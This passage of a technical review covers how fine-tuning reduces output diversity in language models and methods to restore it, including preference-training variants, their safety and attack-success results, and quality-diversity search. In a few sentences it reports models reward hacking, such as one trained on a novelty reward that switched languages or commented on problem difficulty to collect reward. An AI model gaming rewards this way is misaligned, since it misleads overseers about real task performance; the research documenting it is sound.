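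The researchers compared the chat model's answer to each open-ended request with the base model's five answers to find out what the chat model left out. GPT-4 judged how much of the information in each base answer the chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, while the chat answer usually covered the content of the helpful ones. On the controversial questions, most of the base model's answers took one side, yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently across samples.

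Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning filters and combines what the base model already offers. As evidence, they showed that the base model could imitate the chat model without any training if its prompt contained examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer it had to imitate. The best of five imitations shared about as many words with the chat model's answer as two chat answers share with each other on average. That comparison favors the imitations, because it sets the best of five attempts against an average and because the summary reveals much of the content.

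The finding on coverage has limits too. Five samples at temperature 0.5 show little of a base model's range, so the test could easily miss an uncommon but useful viewpoint. The study covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and only English questions. An answer classed as "both" may present only two of the five or six positions people hold on an issue.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, make a more general argument based on answer length. They add up the entropy of every token choice in an answer, including the choice to stop, so a long answer with few options at each step can have as much total entropy as a short one with many. They compared base and fine-tuned versions of three models, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Total entropy fell by between 27% and 97% in mathematics, coding and sentence completion.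 In story writing, all three fine-tuned models had far fewer effective choices per token, yet total entropy rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B and barely changed for Qwen3-8B. It fell by 64% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Higher total entropy doesn't necessarily mean more ideas, because a longer story has more places to vary the wording. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured embedding distance. With length held constant and entropy per token at an average level, fine-tuned models were less varied than base models. But embedding distance rose nearly three times as steeply with entropy in the fine-tuned models. The randomness left after fine-tuning seems to change meaning more and wording less, but it doesn't make up for the lost variety.

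### Three kinds of pluralism

Lake and colleagues describe the change they found as a shift from one kind of pluralism to another. The terms come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes models that represent people with different values. Suppose that 40% of a population holds view A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, and that all four are reasonable.

- A model with Overton pluralism presents all four views in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
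- A model with steerable pluralism argues faithfully for D when a user asks for D's perspective.
- A model with distributional pluralism answers A in 40% of samples, B in 30%, C in 20% and D in 10%.

A model can have one kind of pluralism without the others. If it lists all four views every time, it has perfect Overton pluralism but no output diversity. Sorensen and colleagues found initial evidence that standard alignment reduces distributional pluralism, which fits Lake and colleagues' results.

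Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice can create false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's views that people support. If people hold views A, B, C and D, an answer that presents A, B and an invented view E has a coverage of 2/4 and a validity of 2/3. Both measures depend on whose views are in the reference set.

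Current assistants cover less than the second argument suggests. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans about eight models' answers to 60 questions. On a scale where 1 means that an answer represents every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. A long, balanced-sounding answer can therefore leave out most of what people think, though fine-tuning may not be the cause, since the base models may lack the same views. A model can also stay neutral by avoiding the positions that people hold, and *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that scores on this benchmark fall somewhat as political neutrality rises.

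### Training for coverage

Fine-tuning can reward broad answers directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list several perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. The reward gave up to 1.5 points for covering the viewpoints in a reference set, up to 0.3 for keeping the listed perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. A similarity model matched each perspective to at most one reference viewpoint, so that a vague statement couldn't earn credit for several.

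After training, Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 on a measure of how strongly its answers implied the reference viewpoints. Before training, it scored 27.3 when explicitly asked for several perspectives, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same request. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 with prompting to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. Part of the larger gain on the first measure may reflect its reference viewpoints, which a language model wrote and people then reviewed, so matching them isn't quite the same as representing the public.

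The reward for distinctness needed careful weighting. Without that reward, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote increasingly long and repetitive answers, with no gain in coverage. But when Fu and colleagues gave distinctness the same weight as coverage, the coverage score on situations with five reference viewpoints fell from 54.6 to 43.7, while the share of distinct perspectives rose only from 97.7% to 99.0%. These results concern variety within a single answer, so a model that gave the same complete list every time would still earn the full reward.

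### When one broad answer is enough

For advice, one broad answer is often better than many narrow ones. Someone deciding whether to change careers needs to see the main considerations together, and few users would resample a reply five times to find them. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice because a confident answer that picks one reasonable view can sway the user's judgement. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares model answers with claims from online discussions and finds that models cover fewer viewpoints once the user has revealed a belief.

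A broad answer is much less useful for simulating a population. If a researcher simulates a thousand survey respondents and each one says there are good points on both sides, the results don't show the 40-30-20-10 split. The model could state the percentages in one answer, as in Verbalized Sampling, but that works only for questions with a short list of possible replies. People's stories differ in events, relationships and ways of expressing things. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) therefore compares model outputs with individual human responses, without fixing the categories in advance.

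Repeated search also needs separate attempts, because a model can't fit a hundred complete programs or proofs into one reply. If a checker can discard failures with little computation, a low rate of valid answers only wastes computing time. Which model is better can then depend on the number of samples. Suppose a base model fails half the time and otherwise gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, while a fine-tuned model always gives a valid answer but only ever A (0.7) or B (0.3). In three samples, the fine-tuned model finds 1.6 different valid answers on average and the base model 1.3. In 32 samples, the fine-tuned model still finds only 2, while the base model finds 3.8. Shypula and colleagues took 32 samples per prompt throughout, and they leave open whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

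## The view that preference training can be made to reward diversity

Ordinary preference training scores each answer on its own, so a model gains nothing by giving a different good answer the next time. Several groups have tried to encourage variety by changing which answers they compare, how much each comparison counts, the KL penalty or, as in MARA, the reward. Most of these methods raise diversity, at least on the measures their inventors chose. It is less certain that they keep the alignment gains, because few of the experiments tested safety.

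### Choosing unusual winners

To build a DPO training pair, developers often sample several answers and take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but pick the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has three steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model and score them with a reward model.
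2. Put the answers near the top of the pool's score range in one set and those near the bottom in another. A setting called ρ fixes how much of the range each set covers.
3. Choose the most unusual answer in the top set and reject the most ordinary answer in the bottom set.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool of answers, or if another language model labels it unusual.

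Suppose a pool contains the answers A, B, C and D, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, and some failures that score 0. Ordinary DPO would pair A with a failure. With ρ at 0.2, all four good answers fall in the top set, so DivPO pairs D, the rarest, with the most common failure. At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO. At ρ = 0.5, the top and bottom sets cover the whole pool, and a mediocre answer can be preferred just because it is rare.

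In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They drew 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24% before training, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods drew fresh samples throughout training. The 24% figure overstates the original model's diversity, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The original model produced about 1,400 different first names, compared with about 5,200 after DivPO. But DivPO's training rewarded rare words, which made it easy to do well on a test that counted different words.

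For general requests, training used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Unique words | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 1,393 | 23.6% |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% |

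With ρ at 0.4, DivPO kept DPO's gain in quality without its loss of vocabulary, and its answers were only about 12% longer than DPO's. Raising ρ to 0.5 doubled the length of the answers and lowered the win rate.

Later tests, which counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench instead of distinct words, were less favourable. In one, DivPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 4.34. In another, three models gave about as many distinct answers after DivPO as before, or slightly fewer. One likely reason is that a low-probability answer may be an ordinary idea in unusual words. Another is that DivPO can choose only from answers the model already produces.

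### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, use ordinary preference pairs but give some more weight than others. Their method, DDPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the deviation of the winning answer, which is its average embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt. They first subtract the smallest deviation from each and rescale the results to average one. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, their weights are 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2, so a pair won by the most typical story has no effect and a pair won by the most unusual story counts double.

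Under perfect training, this weighting would be equivalent to adding the logarithm of an answer's weight to its reward. Suppose raters split evenly between A and D, and D has twice A's weight. The loss then counts D as the winner two-thirds of the time, which is equivalent to a reward advantage of ln 2. At β = 0.1, the value Chung and colleagues used, perfect training would multiply D's odds relative to A by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In theory, DDPO could therefore replace one dominant answer with another, but real training stops well short of the optimum, and the stories it uses rarely repeat exactly.

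Chung and colleagues trained models on stories from the Reddit forum for amateur writers, using upvotes as the measure of quality. The best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, came close to the human stories in diversity and to GPT-4o in predicted upvotes. The researchers then judged sets of four stories themselves, working from summaries and without knowing which model had written them. They judged DDPO's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time. They judged it more diverse than the set from ordinary DPO, trained on the same data, in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%. Agreement between judges on the comparison with ordinary DPO was poor, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

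The human-written stories in the training data probably account for much of the variety. Even ordinary DPO on this data gave more diverse stories than GPT-4o did when told to avoid resembling its earlier ones. DDPO also needs several good answers per prompt. With at most four, quality fell, and the researchers had to restore it by setting a minimum weight or selecting better stories, which lost some of the diversity.

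### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model being trained, and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The standard objective gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

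E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y)/α )

When α equals β, this is the ordinary optimum. When α is larger, it's the ordinary optimum at a higher temperature, α/β, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. In the running example with equal rewards, raising α from β to 2β changes the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16, and raises the effective number of answers from 3.3 to 3.8. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than the others' and β is 0.1, the same change in α lowers A's probability from 0.64 to 0.44.

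Unlike ordinary temperature, a whole-answer temperature preserves the ranking of complete answers, so the best one remains the most likely. But it can still make bad answers common if there are enough of them. Suppose half of the reference model's output is made up of 10,000 equally likely bad answers, each scoring 1 point less than the four good ones. With α and β both at 0.1, the optimal model produces a bad answer 0.005% of the time, but raising α to 0.2 increases this to 26%.

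Setting α to 1 would reproduce the split of opinion among raters, apart from the influence of the reference model. Slocum and colleagues found that an intermediate value works better, and suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the study's preference data, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. A model that faithfully represented the minority's choices would then also reproduce its mistakes.

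Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with DPO and with SPL at many temperatures, and 16 answers were sampled for each of 500 prompts. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. On six of the nine, it also beat top-k, top-p and min-p filtering. Quality fell at high settings, but the text seldom turned to nonsense.

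More variety did not always help, as ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL's accuracy with 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's, and SPL needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's accuracy with 128.

### Rewarding answers that differ from the group

GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, which makes it easy to reward an answer for differing from the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. (They are not the group behind *The Choice of Divergence*.) A classifier decides which answers in a group of eight mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

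quality × diversity

If ten samples include four of A, three of B, two of C and one of D, each A differs from six of the other nine samples, so its diversity is 0.67. The diversity of B is 0.78, of C 0.89 and of D 1. When all four are equally good, D's reward is 1.5 times A's.

D's advantage disappears as D becomes more common, so the method is self-correcting. An answer with probability p differs from another random sample with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is its quality multiplied by 1 − p. If A's quality is 1.1 and the others' is 1, then with no KL penalty the rewards are equal when A has a probability of 0.30 and the others have 0.23 each. Under the standard objective, the same lead of 0.1 gave A a probability above 0.999 at β = 0.01.

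Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. They also stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, a step in GRPO that magnifies tiny score differences. The table includes versions with and without that step.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None beyond the released model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
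| Llama 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B | GRPO, no division | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| Llama 8B | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Llama 8B | DARLING, with division | 3.35 | 51.6% |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B | None beyond the released model | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

On the 8B model, DARLING kept all of the original diversity, while GRPO lost more than half. The diversity reward and the change to GRPO were both necessary. DARLING's 6.5-point lead in win rate over GRPO shrank to 2.6 points when GRPO had the same change. On difficult prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard, DARLING scored 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, a gap within the margin of error. The 70B result matters because most work in this area uses much smaller models.

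The diversity scores may be somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the reward and the test probably make the same errors. Multiplying by quality also requires a quality scale with a meaningful zero, which most reward models lack. This mattered little in practice, since adding standardised quality and diversity scores worked nearly as well, producing 5.23 distinct answers.

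The choice of diversity measure mattered more. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in mathematics training, the model learned to collect the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. That model averaged 22.5% accuracy on four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. DARLING also improved pass@128 by 8 to 10 points over GRPO.

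### Rewarding the volume that answers span

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reward the whole group of answers at once. Their method, DQO, turns each answer into an embedding of length 1 and puts the similarities between all pairs in a matrix L. DQO measures the group's diversity as the determinant of L, which equals the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span.

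For two answers with similarity s, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and s in the other two places, so

det L = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

This is the squared area of a parallelogram with sides of length 1. Two unrelated answers (s = 0) score 1, and two identical answers score 0 because the parallelogram is flat. The score is still 0.75 at s = 0.5 but drops to 0.19 at s = 0.9, so the penalty falls mainly on near-duplicates.

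The objective adds α · log det L, where α is the weight on diversity, to the rewards of the k answers in the group and subtracts the usual KL penalty. Chen and colleagues show that reward then acts like the length of an embedding, so better answers and more varied answers both increase the volume the group spans.

If two answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a single duplicate would outweigh every other consideration. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry. For two answers, the determinant becomes 4 − s², and its logarithm ranges only from 1.10 for duplicates to 1.39 for unrelated answers. This makes training more stable, but α now multiplies a difference of only 0.29.

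Average distance would be simpler, but a model can score well on it with very few ideas. If two of four answers sit at one point in the embedding space and two at the opposite point, their average cosine distance is 1.33, the highest possible for four answers. Four unrelated answers score only 1. The determinant ranks the two sets correctly, giving 0 to the clustered answers and 1 to the unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues saw the same weakness in average distance when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and drew 100 samples. GRPO converged on one city, a version of DQO that used average distance favoured two, and the determinant version recommended the widest range.

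They also report that DQO substantially increased diversity in instruction following, summarisation, story writing and grade-school mathematics without reducing quality. However, the determinant measures only differences that the embedding model captures. For mathematics, they also had to score answers with a reward model, because rewarding only the correctness of final answers led to reward hacking.

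### Recovering answers from the base model

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer built ReDiPO around the problem that DivPO can't solve, which is that an assistant may have stopped producing some good answers altogether. The base model often still gives them, though in rambling or unsafe form. Samuel and colleagues turn those answers into training data for ordinary DPO:

1. Sample 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the assistant for each prompt.
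2. Have the assistant rewrite every base-model answer in its own style, keeping the subject, stance and facts.
3. Discard answers that a judge model considers unsafe, and any whose reward score is more than 15% below the assistant's average for that prompt. Drop prompts with fewer than ten answers left, or fewer than two from the base model.
4. Calculate each answer's marginal diversity, which is one minus its embedding similarity to the closest other answer.
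5. Pair answers whose reward scores differ by no more than 6 points, and label the more diverse one as chosen.
6. Keep the quarter of pairs with the largest diversity gaps and train the assistant on them.

Because the two answers in a pair have similar quality scores, the pair mainly teaches the assistant to prefer the less redundant answer. The rewriting removes differences in style that the assistant might otherwise learn.

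The 5,535 training prompts covered open questions, brainstorming and creative writing. For Llama, the quality threshold removed 58% of the answers. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that the original subject was fully or partly preserved in 93% of them for Olmo 3, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Many of the Qwen failures were rewrites of empty or incoherent base-model answers.

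The table compares ReDiPO with DPO and DivPO trained for the same number of steps. Distinct answers are out of ten samples on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Version | Distinct answers | MT-Bench | IFEval | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 8.78 | 5.48 | 0.349 | 41.3% |
| | Assistant | 2.56 | 7.45 | 0.817 | 4.2% |
| | DPO | 2.56 | 7.11 | 0.813 | 6.3% |
| | DivPO | 2.57 | 7.28 | 0.832 | 5.0% |
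| | ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 0.812 | 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 8.17 | 5.01 | 0.229 | 55.4% |
| | Assistant | 5.57 | 6.92 | 0.823 | 10.4% |
| | DPO | 5.17 | 6.70 | 0.819 | 9.2% |
| | DivPO | 5.23 | 7.06 | 0.828 | 9.2% |
| | ReDiPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 0.843 | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 8.79 | 4.38 | 0.089 | 52.5% |
| | Assistant | 5.16 | 6.48 | 0.743 | 22.5% |
| | DPO | 3.67 | 6.46 | 0.645 | 36.7% |
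| | DivPO | 4.97 | 6.08 | 0.604 | 25.0% |
| | ReDiPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 0.684 | 19.2% |

ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap between the assistant and the base model in the number of distinct answers. These gains far exceed the margins of error of about half an answer, and they also hold on a measure other than the embedding distance used in training. The right target may be lower than the base model's score, since some of its variety is rubbish.

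Most alignment gains survived. Arena-Hard scores stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the assistant's. IFEval scores fell by about 6 points on Llama, though DPO and DivPO did worse. Attack success fell on all three models, but each drop was smaller than the margin of error, so the results show no measurable change in safety.

System prompts asking the assistants for unusual answers raised the count to only 3.75 on Qwen, 6.34 on Olmo 3 and 5.21 on Llama. These prompts are a weaker baseline than Verbalized Sampling.

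Samuel and colleagues removed steps one at a time on Olmo 3 to find out which ones matter. Choosing pairs at random left only 5.76 distinct answers, barely above the assistant's 5.57, so most of the diversity gain depends on the diversity labels. Without rewriting, the count was 6.64. Removing the quality filter or the limit on score differences reduced diversity only slightly (to 7.21 and 7.18). Samuel and colleagues credit those two steps with protecting helpfulness and safety, but the evidence is weak. Attack success was 9.2% without the filter and 9.6% without the limit, compared with 8.3% with both, and these differences are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points.

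Tightening the limit on score differences from 6 points to 1 raised the MT-Bench score from 6.96 to 7.13 but lowered the count from 7.43 to 6.93, so some trade-off between variety and quality remains.

For example, when asked to invent an underground monster for a video game, Qwen's assistant version kept describing the ghost of a lost child. After ReDiPO, its monsters included spiders that absorb the void, obsidian sentinels and a stone made from lost pets. The analysis counted all ten of its monsters as distinct, though seven of their names contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom".

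### How far the safety results go

The main experiments on DivPO, DDPO, SPL and DARLING did not include a safety benchmark, so most of what researchers know about this loss of safety comes from Samuel and colleagues. They also compared ReDiPO with DDPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 prompts from the Reddit story data.

| Measure | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers in ten | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| MT-Bench | 5.29 | 7.38 |
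| IFEval | 0.566 | 0.817 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Attack success rate | 29.6% | 7.5% |

DDPO gave more variety, but its attack success rate was about seven times the original assistant's 4.2%, and it lost much of the assistant's helpfulness. The loss weighting may not have caused these problems, because the training data differed too. DDPO was trained on stories people wrote on Reddit, while ReDiPO was trained on model answers that had passed safety and quality filters. A fair test of the weighting would apply it to ReDiPO's filtered answers. ReDiPO's attack success rate in this comparison was 7.5%, higher than the original assistant's, although the margins of error overlap.

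On Llama, ordinary DPO also made 40 previously safe responses unsafe, compared with 23 for DivPO and 7 for ReDiPO. Samuel and colleagues had trained the DPO version to favour answers with higher instruction-following scores, which may have taught it to comply more readily. Further preference training can therefore weaken safety even when it doesn't reward diversity.

The safety test was narrow. It used only direct requests, without the disguises and role-play that attackers often add, and it took only each model's most likely response. Testing only that response is a poor way to evaluate a method that changes what happens on repeated sampling. A model that refuses 95% of the time would pass, yet it would have a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten samples. Samuel and colleagues also allowed some loss of safety when choosing a checkpoint. They kept the most diverse one whose share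 of safe answers on ordinary prompts had fallen by no more than 15 percentage points.

Each result comes from one training run, so the margins of error reflect the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. DARLING's results on a 70-billion-parameter model suggest that diversity rewards can work at larger scale, but they don't show how those rewards affect safety at that scale.

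### Repetition that the measures miss

A model may score well on a diversity measure while repeating itself in ways the measure doesn't capture. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories, and finds that both remained repetitive even after training designed to preserve diversity. On this view, earlier methods appeared successful partly because their diversity was measured by wording and embeddings.

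Some developers target a known repetition directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Paech and colleagues used preference training on individual tokens to suppress overused words and phrases with about 90% effectiveness and less than a 1% loss of quality. But the repetition may move elsewhere. The same study found that when models were given a list of banned names, their stories concentrated on new ones.

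Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *PRISM* that training can also increase variety without preference judgements. They collected answers from several teacher models, selected a varied set for each prompt and used it for SFT. During training and use, they also added random noise to the embeddings of a few special tokens, so that different noise could lead to different answers. On story prompts, this raised the embedding diversity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Verbalized Sampling had similar diversity (42.1) but lower quality (42.3). Most of the added diversity came from the varied training set, which produced 40.1 without any noise. The noise mainly improved quality, by 9 points, which is surprising because it was meant to select among different answers.

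Other researchers have started reusing these methods. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes retraining DDPO from its published code for comparison. The retests of DivPO are more informative because they used a stricter count of distinct answers than the original experiments, and DivPO did not raise that count in any of them. Three of DivPO's inventors also worked on DARLING, so only the retest by Samuel and colleagues was done by an outside group. DivPO and DARLING were both developed at Meta, but their publication doesn't show that Meta trains its released assistants this way.

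## The view that diversity should come from a search around the model

The methods in the last section change a model's weights, which puts its helpfulness and safety at some risk. Another view is that developers should leave the weights unchanged and get variety from a separate program that queries the model. The program requests answers, stores the good ones and steers later requests toward kinds of answers the stored set lacks. The assistant itself can then stay narrow and reliable. Verbalized Sampling works a little like this, since a model writing a list has its earlier entries in context, but an outside program can store thousands of answers and discard the bad ones.

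The techniques come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions, makes random changes to the copies (mutation) and decides which ones to keep (selection). Long before language models, researchers in that field knew that a search that keeps only the best candidates tends to settle early on one or a few solutions and then stop improving.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed ignoring the goal altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from those already found. The novelty of a candidate x is

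ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is most like that of x. They come from the current population and from an archive, a permanent store of candidates that were novel when the search found them. A new candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single number describes behaviour, the archive contains 1, 2, 3 and 9, and k is 2. A candidate at 2.5 has 2 and 3 as its nearest neighbours and scores 0.5. A candidate at 6 has 3 and 9 as neighbours and scores 3, so the search favours it as a parent even if it performs badly.

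A search that ignores the goal can reach it faster than one that rewards progress toward it, if that progress is misleading. Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The conventional, goal-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. This favoured robots stuck in nearby dead ends, because the real route first led away from the goal. Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing where no robot had finished before. In the harder of two mazes, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the goal-based search and 4 for random selection. Novelty search and the goal-based search always solved the easier maze, but the goal-based search took three times as many evaluations.

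These results depended on the maze's outer walls. With two walls removed, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering farther into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the goal-based search. Text is similarly unbounded, since a search could keep finding new but meaningless texts forever. A reliable assistant could limit the search as the walls did, because most of what it writes is at least a readable answer. This is a good reason to pair a narrow model with a search for novelty, provided the model can still write answers different enough for the search to find something new.

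### MAP-Elites, with a worked example

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a search that looks for quality and variety together. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the standard form of quality-diversity search, which keeps many good solutions that differ from one another instead of a single best one. It works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of quality and a few descriptors, which are the features in which solutions should differ. Divide each descriptor into ranges, so that together they form a grid.
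2. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its solution and mutate the copy.
4. Measure the new solution's quality and features.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the new solution there. If not, keep whichever of the two solutions is better.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

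Suppose someone wants short stories that vary in genre (romance, mystery or horror) and ending (happy, open or tragic), which gives a 3-by-3 grid. A judge rates each story's quality from 0 to 1. The first three stories are two happy romances, rated 0.6 and 0.8, and a tragic horror story, rated 0.5. Both romances fall in the same cell, so the weaker one is dropped immediately. The table shows the next four rounds.

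| Round | Parent | New story | Result | Coverage | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Two cells filled | 2/9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | Happy romance (0.8) | Happy mystery (0.4) | Fills an empty cell | 3/9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Happy mystery (0.4) | Tragic horror (0.7) | Replaces the 0.5 story | 3/9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Happy romance (0.8) | Happy romance (0.75) | Discarded | 3/9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | Tragic horror (0.7) | Open-ended horror (0.3) | Fills an empty cell | 4/9 | 2.2 |

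Coverage is the share of cells filled. Total quality, usually called the QD-score, is the sum of the ratings in the grid. An assistant that wrote only happy romances could never exceed a coverage of 1/9 or a QD-score of 1, however many samples it produced.

In round 2, a mediocre mystery led to a better horror story than the one in the archive. A search that kept only the two best stories would already have dropped the mystery. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and give it as one reason why the best solution MAP-Elites finds is often better than the best one found by searches that select for quality alone.

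The example also shows a weakness in the score. The program discarded a romance rated 0.75 and kept a horror story rated 0.3, because it compares each story only with others in the same cell. Any story rated above zero raises the total when it fills an empty cell, so a large archive of poor stories can have a high QD-score.

### Language models as mutation operator and judge

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models both to vary texts and to evaluate them, since random changes to a story's letters would nearly always ruin it and no simple formula can tell whether it is a romance. Its method, QDAIF, runs MAP-Elites with a language model as the mutation operator. The model receives stored texts as examples and writes a similar one. To rate the new text's quality, the program prompts a second model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether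 the text is a good story on the topic, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. To place the text in the grid, it uses the probabilities of the answers to another question, such as whether the story is a romance or horror.

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" tested QDAIF on opinions about eating vegetables and on stories about a spy and a politician, with 2,000 rounds per run. By the judge model's ratings, QDAIF had a significantly higher QD-score than every alternative, including repeated sampling from a fixed prompt and a search for quality alone. Human ratings were much less favourable. On a version of the QD-score based on them, QDAIF scored 0.772, the fixed prompt 0.767 and the quality-only search 0.650. The raters also gave the fixed prompt's texts a higher average mark for quality, 4.1 against 3.9 for QDAIF's. The raters were some of the researchers and their colleagues,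 who didn't know which method had produced each text.

In another test, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems on a grid of five genres and five tones. Each of the 25 cells could contribute up to 10 points for quality, so the highest possible total was 250. After 200 rounds, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 separately requested poems and 99 for repeatedly rewriting a single starting poem. But it never filled some cells, including some for limericks. Bradley and colleagues then tried naming a random genre and tone in each rewriting request. That version did about as well as asking GPT-4 for a new poem of a random genre and tone each time, without any search.

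Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if one can move directly through the grid of features. A user can ask an assistant for a dark limerick, whereas a designer can't just ask for the fastest robot of a given height and weight. Models have also become better at following such requests. When users can name the kinds of answer they want, a list of specific requests may give as much variety as an evolutionary search. The search is more useful when nobody knows how to ask for what is missing, as with a program that must behave in an unusual way when it runs.

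### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work has moved toward such problems. *MadEvolve* (2026) calls quality-diversity search a core component of AlphaEvolve and similar systems for discovering algorithms. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that Rainbow Teaming stores prompts that attack a model, while QDAIF stores the model's answers.

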